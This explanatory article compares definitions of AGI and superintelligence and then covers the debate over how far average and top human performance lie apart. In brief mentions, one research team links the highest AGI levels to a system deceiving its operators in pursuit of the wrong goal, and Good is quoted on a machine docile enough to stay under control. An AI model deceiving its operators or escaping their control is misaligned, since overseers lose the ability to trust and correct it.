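# AGI and superintelligence as levels of capability, and the gap between average and top human performance

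## What do "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI, or just "superintelligence") are two levels of ability that an AI system might reach. AGI is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at virtually all of them. Authors disagree about almost every part of these definitions. Except in discussions of a particular author's definition, "human ability" in the definition of AGI here means the ability of the median person, who does better than about half of all people.

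Together the terms describe AI advancing in two steps, first to ordinary human ability and then past the best that people can do. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared this progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, barring disasters or a decision to stop, each level would lead to the next "soon after", meaning within decades, though he thought years would not be an unreasonable guess.

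Chalmers therefore distinguishes three levels, one more than the popular picture. The gap between AI and AI+ is the gap between an average person and the most intelligent one. In the popular picture, this gap is either missing or considered too small to need a name.

The labels also assume that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Chalmers stated this assumption openly and wrote that the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense without it. He adopted a single intelligence scale as a simplification and promised to return to the argument without that scale.

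### Performance and generality

A system can be impressive for its performance, which is how well it does a given task, or for its generality, which is the range of tasks it can do at all. A single scale combines the two. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes "degree of intelligence" from "generality of intelligence", and adds that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

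Chess programs have very high performance but almost no generality. In November 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, despite starting two pawns down. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and no human expert can do this nearly as well by hand. Neither program can write a letter or plan a holiday. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says that the models that drive cars are likewise intelligent only within their own domain. An ordinary adult, by contrast, is mediocre at chess and hopeless at predicting protein structures, but can get by at thousands of other tasks.

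Even within one task, "superhuman" usually describes results over many attempts, not every judgement. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, about another leading chess program, includes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until someone plays the moves out. This error matters little for chess results, since Stockfish would still beat the human in a match. It matters more for any definition that requires a machine to be better than people at "everything", because someone has to decide how narrowly to define each task.

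As most people use the term, AGI requires both breadth and a certain level of performance. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that some people apply the term to Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many tasks, for its breadth alone. More often, it says, people reserve the term for systems with at least human-level general competence. The site also predicts that an AI will probably far outdo people at some important tasks well before it matches them at all the others, a pattern many researchers call jaggedness. If that is right, when a system "reaches human level" depends on which ability is measured, and by the time its weakest ability reaches that level, its strongest may be far beyond any human's.

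### How to place a machine among people

Calling a machine "at human level" on a task places it somewhere in the range of human scores. As an invented example, suppose that adults type 40 words a minute on average and that their speeds follow a bell curve.

The median is the score with half of the people above it and half below. On a bell curve it equals the average, so here it is 40 words a minute. A percentile is the percentage of people with a lower score, so someone at the 84th percentile types faster than 84% of adults. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the scores spread. On any bell curve, about 84% of people score lower than one SD above the average, and about 99.9% score lower than three SDs above it. If the SD is 15 words a minute, those two points are 55 and 85 words a minute.

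Suppose a program types 70 words a minute, which is two standard deviations (SDs) above the average for adults and faster than roughly 98% of them. Professional typists in this example average 75 words a minute with an SD of 10, so the program is half an SD below their average and faster than only about 31% of them. If the fastest typist alive manages 200, the program is about a third as fast. Its speed is the same in all three comparisons, but the reference group, the people it is measured against, changes. A headline that an AI "outperforms humans" therefore means very little unless the reader knows whether those humans were average adults, professionals or champions.

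Percentiles also have a ceiling. A program that types 201 words a minute and one that types 20,000 both beat everybody, so both score 100%, even though the first barely beats the fastest human and the second is about 100 times faster. This hardly matters for AGI, which is set somewhere in the middle of the human range, but it matters a good deal for superintelligence, which is beyond the top of that range. Some other measure is needed to express how far beyond.

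A typing test covers only one task. The person with the median typing speed is not the person with the median score at chess or arithmetic, and probably nobody is median at everything. "The average human across all tasks" is therefore a composite that is useful for setting a standard, rather than a person researchers could test.

### Where the two terms came from

Superintelligence was defined before AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided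 that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Good's argument requires a machine better than the best designers, because the average person cannot design a computer, and a machine that only matched the average person would not set off an explosion. His wording sets an even higher standard. To surpass any person at all intellectual activities, a machine must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. The standard is again a composite, this time of the top performers in each field, and no living person could meet it either.

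The term "AGI" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud, a researcher there, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take the place of human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. Gubrud's examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. His definition does not require consciousness or any competence irrelevant to the job.

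Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" puts both levels into one definition, seemingly on purpose. He argued that a machine that reasoned like a person would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without first needing a 20-year education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he concluded. He expected real systems to develop in odd forms and bypass human equivalence.

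Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the term "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel learned of it only after he had started using the term himself. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI", their working title. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled thinking that the term lacked pizazz. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007.

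Goertzel wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. The term that spread therefore described breadth and named a field of research, without setting a score that a system would have to reach.

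*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave the definition of superintelligence that most later authors start from: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skill, wisdom and creative work in science. Bostrom left open whether it would be a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), posted to a mailing list that August, gives nearly the same definition and distinguishes minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are better in kind.

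Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by AISafety.info, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. His earlier definition compared it with the "best human brains" rather than with "humans". He probably did not mean to lower the standard, but the 2014 wording does not explicitly require exceeding the best humans.

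### The missing human in "human-level"

Good, and Bostrom in 1998, said explicitly that a superintelligent machine had to outperform the best people. Writers were much vaguer about human-level AI. Bostrom's 1998 paper uses "human-level" throughout without saying which human. Part of the reason may be that he was estimating hardware. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gave roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out an alternative estimate of 10¹⁴ from the retina. With a thousandfold uncertainty about any brain, the difference between an average brain and a brilliant one hardly mattered. Bostrom also expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, partly because faster processors alone would double a machine's thinking speed every 18 months or so, and this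 made the exact threshold for human-level AI less important.

The practical tests proposed for AGI implicitly compare machines with particular groups of people. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) collects several. Goertzel's "robot college student test" requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree, so the comparison is with graduates. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred an "employment test" based on the jobs people are paid to do, which compares machines with whoever holds each job. Neither group is the same as the average adult. AISafety.info's entry for "human-level AI" names the average human as the comparison. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead reserves the term for systems that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on projects that last months.

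### Which humans, which tasks, by what margin

A definition of AGI or superintelligence has to specify which humans the machine must match or beat, on which tasks, and by how much. Some early definitions specify all three, and others leave one unspecified.

| Term | Which humans | Which tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
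| AGI (Gubrud) | Unspecified ("the human brain") | Industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | None required |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
| AI (Chalmers) | The average human | Intelligence on one assumed scale | None required |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | The same scale | Any |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | The same scale | As far as from mouse to human |

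Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. Bostrom's list includes wisdom and social skill, which few tests measure, while METR's usage covers only non-physical work. A recent framework from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains taken from psychology (Fortune, 2026).

Small changes in these choices move a system from one level to another. A machine that was as good as the average person at every desk job, but not as good as experts at any, would be AI in Chalmers's sense but not AGI in METR's. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would be AI+, but it would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense or superintelligent in Bostrom's, because both required more than a narrow win. Neither said how much more. Chalmers did, requiring a gap above humans as large as the gap between a mouse and a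 human, but nobody has a scale for measuring either gap.

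## How do the leading definitions draw the two levels?

Many recent definitions of AGI refer back to a scale with five levels of performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed it in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* after comparing nine earlier definitions. They wanted a common language, similar to the standard levels of driving automation, for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. The scale covers both narrow systems, which do one clearly defined kind of task, and general ones.

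| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator Dall-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
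| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold and Stockfish |

General systems at the first four levels are called "Emerging AGI", "Competent AGI" and so on, while those at Level 5 are called artificial superintelligence. The team thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what many earlier authors had meant by AGI. In a revision dated September 2025, they renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile.

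The percentiles for Levels 2 to 4 count only adults who have the relevant skill. For written English, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The restriction makes the standard much higher for skills most people never learn. The median adult cannot translate Finnish, so a program that managed a few simple sentences would beat the median adult but still be far worse than the median person who can translate it. A system that only matched the median person at every task would be AGI by the median-person standard, but might not even be Competent at specialised tasks.

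A system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities also vary across tasks. The system must be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. It does not need to have a body or to have been deployed. Autonomy has a separate scale, because the people running a very capable system may choose not to let it act alone.

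To count as superintelligent on this scale, a system must outperform everyone, by any margin. The step up from Exceptional is still large. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile is about 2.3 SDs above the median, while the best person in a million is almost 4.8 SDs above it. A system that had climbed from the bottom of Competent (the median) to the bottom of Exceptional (the 99th percentile) would be slightly less than halfway to matching that person.

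The team separated the upper levels because they expected different dangers at each. They associated Expert AGI with economic disruption and large job losses. They associated Exceptional AGI and superintelligence with most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal. A definition with only two levels would give policymakers less warning of either kind of danger.

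*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scale grades performance finely but treats generality as either "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels of generality instead. The objection seems fair. A system expert at 60% of cognitive tasks and one expert at 5% both fall short of Expert AGI, and the scale does little to show how different they are.

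### Which adults?

Google DeepMind researchers have since used other comparison groups. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) described an AGI level as a floor under a system's abilities, with spikes of higher ability above it. They wanted to measure the spikes because a system with the right ones could transform parts of the economy long before its floor reached AGI. For instance, a system whose floor was only Competent might replace workers in some sectors if its strengths matched the work.

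They allowed the comparison group to be either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 SDs above the human average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 SDs below it on a set of visual puzzles. Only the mathematics average came from people they called experts, so part of the difference between the two scores comes from the comparison groups. They offered the numbers only to illustrate the method, but a real assessment could easily mix comparison groups in the same way.

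In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing machines with a third group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). They would give people and machines the same tests in ten areas, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of people the machine outperforms in each. They aimed to replace speculation about how close AGI is with measurement.

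They singled out two results. A system above the median in all ten areas would match at least half of the sample and probably do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They also considered requiring a system to match the sample's best score, but warned that the reliability of a maximum is hard to judge. A practical sample is also unlikely to include the full range of human ability. With this method, it is therefore much easier to show that a system has passed the average person than to show that it has passed the best one.

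### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. They wanted a fixed standard because they thought critics were raising theirs each time AI mastered another skill.

To do this they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on test results. It gave them ten domains:

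- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10% of the total score and is divided into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth 2%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

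The 57% figure is the share of available points that GPT-5 earned, not its percentile rank among adults. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than having a college degree. A typical graduate would score lower, and many would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgement.

They acknowledged that adding up the domain scores can greatly overstate how useful a system is. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90% despite having a form of amnesia. They recommended publishing all ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores are combined, on the grounds that general intelligence means being adequate in every domain. It uses a family of averages that penalise weak domains to different degrees. One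 of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues used Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence. They proposed no test for it, and their AGI score cannot serve as one because it stops at 100%. They also named other kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research and development without people, and "replacement AI" could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their definition of AGI does not cover either.

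### From the median human to an entire research field

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, placed the two levels much further apart. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equated this with Competent AGI on the 2023 scale, which is not quite right because that level requires matching the median skilled adult. The two standards are nearly the same for everyday tasks but very different for surgery planning or contract law.

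Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They described tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI reliably does better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that would mean surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. They compared the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. In 1998, Bostrom had refused to count companies and the scientific community as intellects, but Genewein and colleagues use groups of this kind as the benchmark for ASI.

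The 2010 limit fixes the standard, which in any comparison to humans would otherwise rise as better tools made people more capable. A group with unlimited technology could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer, but ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

They also considered defining ASI as a system that gains almost nothing from working with a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because it might set the standard considerably higher, since people can use AI to increase their own abilities. They also worried that readers would think such a system did not need people, even though people would still have to use it to produce anything they found worthwhile.

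The definitions are so far apart because the paper describes possible routes from AGI to ASI, such as larger models, new algorithms, groups of cooperating AIs and AIs that improve AI. The team needed a clear difference between the start and end of these routes. They deliberately left the exact thresholds vague and based both definitions only loosely on the Legg-Hutter measure, a formal score of general intelligence.

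As a result, the gap between AGI and ASI is wide. Genewein and colleagues remarked that a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but does not exceed them, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They did not name this level because their paper had no use for a separate term. The gap covers the whole upper half of human ability and, beyond that, the distance from the best individual to a research field of thousands.

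Shane Legg is an author of three papers that set different standards for an ordinary level of ability. The 2023 scale uses the median skilled adult, the proposal by Burnell and colleagues uses the median adult with a secondary education, and *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human. The differences probably reflect the papers' different purposes rather than a change of mind, but they mean that "human-level" is not a fixed standard at DeepMind.

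### AGI near the top of the human range

Some authors reserve "AGI" for systems that match the best people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, does this in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people differ too much for a single "human level" to exist, and that AI's abilities would be uneven anyway. He still wants names for several levels of capability because he thinks each would affect society differently.

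Aguirre's lowest level of interest is "human-competitive" general-purpose AI, or weak AGI. He describes it in his table as performing tasks at the average human level, but in his text as matching a typical professional, which is a higher standard for most work. "Expert-competitive" AI, or partial AGI, does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. Full AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. To picture full AGI, he suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of combined into a single tireless worker.

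Aguirre acknowledged that no individual could meet this standard. He wrote that full AGI has the kind of intelligence that a large collection of top experts would have if combined. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI well below his. They considered nearly the same idea and excluded it, writing that their AGI is not a "superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know and can do.

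His superintelligence goes further, surpassing even the collective expertise of humanity. At a minimum, he described many copies of full AGI running at 100 times human speed and coordinating well. That minimum is close to what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise. His powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *Keep the Future Human* cites the phrase when describing superintelligence. Amodei wanted to describe how much good AI could do in medicine and other fields if its development went well, so he had reason to pick a system capable of major discoveries.

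Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also sets a high bar for AGI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily, he said he had always defined AGI as a system that can use "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess". He proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He has also asked whether an AI that plays Go like a champion could have invented the game. Both tests describe what he thinks research still has to achieve, and very few people in history could pass either.

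Hassabis therefore sets a much higher standard for AGI than his own company's papers do. Legg's terms clarify the difference. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, in the same summary, covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence comes after that. Minimal AGI matches the definition of AGI that Legg gave the Dwarkesh Podcast, a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do, "possibly more".

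Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. By his estimate, two people who agree about the technology could still disagree by several years about when AGI arrives, if one means minimal AGI and the other full AGI. He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails. If they find none, it passes. This search addresses the problem that no list of tasks is complete, but it makes the result depend on how hard the teams look.

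Other definitions merge the two levels. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Chalmers would have called that AI+. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast with Amodei and Hassabis introduced AGI as AI smarter than humans at just about everything.

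### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter sets out the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the definition describes the technology that OpenAI's commitments are about and does not provide a test for it.

Morris and colleagues liked that the definition concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that economic value offers something to measure. But they objected that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also found it unclear whether a capable system would still count if legal or ethical reasons kept it from ever doing much valuable work.

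The charter does not say which humans the system must outperform. Morris and colleagues placed its definition at Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile, but its wording does not require that level. On a natural reading, a system slightly better than the typical worker in most jobs outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises another common definition, a machine that can do the intellectual tasks a human can, for the same omission. If a definition leaves "human" open, a company can choose which humans to compare its system with after seeing how the system performs, and the charter seems to allow this too.

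Forecasters also use economic definitions and others that don't directly compare systems with people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one based on measurable effects on the whole economy and another based on automating all or nearly all AI research and development. A system could meet the second definition while being mediocre at law or poetry.

### The definitions compared

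The table compares the main definitions on the points that any definition of AGI or superintelligence has to settle. "None" under "margin" means that matching the reference group is enough.

| Definition | Reference group | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every human | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Any |
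| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult proficient in everything tested | Ten cognitive domains | None |
| Superintelligence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unspecified ("humans") | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | A better result in about a tenth of the time |
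| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Top human experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Superintelligence (Aguirre) | Humanity's collective expertise | All domains | "Far" |
| AGI (Hassabis) | The most gifted people, such as Einstein | The full range of human cognition | None |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | None |
| Full AGI (Legg) | People with exceptional achievements | The full range of human cognition | None |
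| AGI (OpenAI) | Unspecified ("humans") | Most economically valuable work | Any |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Any, plus 10 to 100 times human speed |

### Classifying one imagined system

Suppose a system performs at exactly the 90th percentile of professionals in every field of cognitive work, so the top tenth in each field, such as law or physics, still outperform it. Suppose it can also learn new skills and work for weeks without supervision.

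This system is an Expert AGI on the 2023 scale if "skilled adults" means professionals. For many skills, the term covers a wider group. In the earlier typing example, adults averaged 40 words a minute with an SD of 15, and professional typists averaged 75 with an SD of 10. The 90th percentile of the professionals is about 88 words a minute, which is 3.2 SDs above the average for all adults and faster than about 99.9% of them. The system might therefore rate as Exceptional at tasks that most adults can do, with no change in its ability. It is not superintelligent on either comparison, because many people in every field outperform it.

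Hendrycks and colleagues would very likely classify a system that could compete with professionals in every field as AGI. Such a system would need close to full marks for knowledge, reasoning and memory under their scoring, though it could still lose points on something few jobs demand, such as reaction time. If it reached 100%, it would have the same score as a system that had only just qualified for full marks.

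The system also easily meets Legg's standard for minimal AGI. It does not reach full AGI, which includes the achievements of the most exceptional people. It also fails Hassabis's test, because a physicist better than 90% of the profession in 1911 would not have discovered general relativity. Nor is it powerful AI in Amodei's sense, because Nobel Prize winners are much rarer than one professional in ten.

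The answer is less certain under Aguirre's definitions. His text requires full AGI to match top experts, which would make this system only expert-competitive, or partial AGI. But his table requires full AGI to perform "at or beyond expert level", and somebody better than 90% of professionals is surely an expert. OpenAI's charter is similarly ambiguous. The system appears to qualify because it outperforms nearly everyone who does economically valuable cognitive work, but it would fall short if the charter implies the 99th percentile.

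Genewein and colleagues would place the system well above AGI and well below ASI, in the region they left unnamed, and would accept that it is arguably a form of superintelligence. It ranks lower under every other definition in the table. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a large number of copies might qualify even though one does not. That probably depends on the problem, because extra copies would help a great deal with work that divides into many parts, but much less with a proof that only the best few mathematicians alive could find.

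## How far apart are average and top human performers?

On many definitions, the upper half of the range of human ability lies between AGI and superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how wide it is. Some think brilliant people differ very little from ordinary ones on a scale that includes other kinds of mind, and that AI will therefore pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Critics point to tests and occupations in which the best people do many times better than the average.

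### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that the human range is narrow comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. He wrote that people imagine a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other humans in everyday life. He drew a much longer scale that extends far beyond Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, with the last two almost side by side.

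Yudkowsky placed the village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence because their brains share one design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compared to engine tweaks. Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in brain design. Neuron counts also support this placement. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, while the standard deviation of brain size among people is only about 10%.

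He also thought that a mind could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. He wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and that they need their full power to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This claim doesn't depend on the other one, because Einstein could be far above ordinary people and still be far below the best possible mind.

When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence.

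People draw conclusions about the pace of AI progress from Yudkowsky's diagram. If the effort of building a mind is proportional to distance on his scale, AI developers should get from the village idiot to Einstein in a small fraction of the time it takes them to reach the village idiot.

### Rocket cars and harmful mutations

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, disputes this inference in *The range of human intelligence*. It argues that human performance varies widely on the tasks people care about, and that the similarity of human brains reveals little about how hard it is to build a machine that crosses that range.

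Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explained the problem with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Somebody building their first car sees this and concludes that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be fast too. But a slow rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. It may just have a broken fuel tank that can be fixed in an afternoon, while the home-made car may need two centuries of engineering. Similarly, the smartest people may be better-built examples of the same human design.

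Evolution could explain why people vary like this. New mutations appear in every generation, and those that affect the brain are more likely to damage it than improve it. Natural selection removes the harmful ones slowly, so a population always carries some, and different people carry different ones. Intelligence would therefore vary between people whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so AI Impacts concluded that we can learn very little from this variation about how hard it is to engineer one.

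Grace pointed out that the original argument would also apply to the dead. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago and did not then quickly surpass the living. She allowed that the argument from mutations would weaken if the harm from a typical mutation was closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. She also thought that learning more about why people differ could support a firmer conclusion.

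Grace's argument undermines Yudkowsky's inference, but it does not show that AI would cross the human range slowly. An AI that performed like an average person might resemble a rocket car with a leak, which a few repairs could take to the top of the range, or it might be a slow machine of some other kind. We cannot tell which from the similarity of human brains, because the AI is not a human brain.

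On his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's common-sense argument forceful, but he also found AI Impacts' evidence "overall very convincing". That evidence includes the decades that computers took to cross the human range in several games. He then looked for theories that could reconcile the two, starting with one about harmful mutations.

### What researchers have measured

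AI Impacts has collected varied evidence that the range is wide. In one year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The fastest runners cover 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones, and a mile about four times as fast, although their bodies have nearly the same design. Some people cannot do a given task at all. AI Impacts was cautious about what causes the gaps at the top, which might come from learning or motivation as much as from general ability.

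The psychologist David Wechsler, who later created the most widely used IQ tests, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's review, Wechsler searched the literature for measurements of large groups and found about ninety suitable sets, each covering from 200 to almost 100,000 people. For each trait, he divided the value for the second-highest person in every thousand by the value for the second-lowest. Leaving out the very highest and lowest reduced the effect of freak cases.

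The ratios were small, including 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a difficult learning task. Wechsler inferred that people differ much less than they usually believe. He thought even a genius had only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight advantage led to vast differences in what they produced.

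Stephenson admired the book but doubted that the result would hold for mental abilities. University College London gave about 400 applicants a year a two-hour intelligence test, and the scores near the two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He added that a test with more questions would widen the gap, because quick candidates would solve many more of them while slow ones would still solve few. He wrote that the answer depended entirely on what one takes to be "units of amount".

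Scientific output varies far more than card-sorting performance. The physicist William Shockley counted publications in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) and found that some researchers produced new science at least 50 times as fast as others. AI Impacts cites the same paper as showing that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive group. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from Shockley's data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

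Shockley found that publication rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation (SD) therefore multiplies output by a fixed amount, rather than adding a fixed amount as on an ordinary bell curve. If one SD triples output, someone three SDs above the median produces 27 times the median output.

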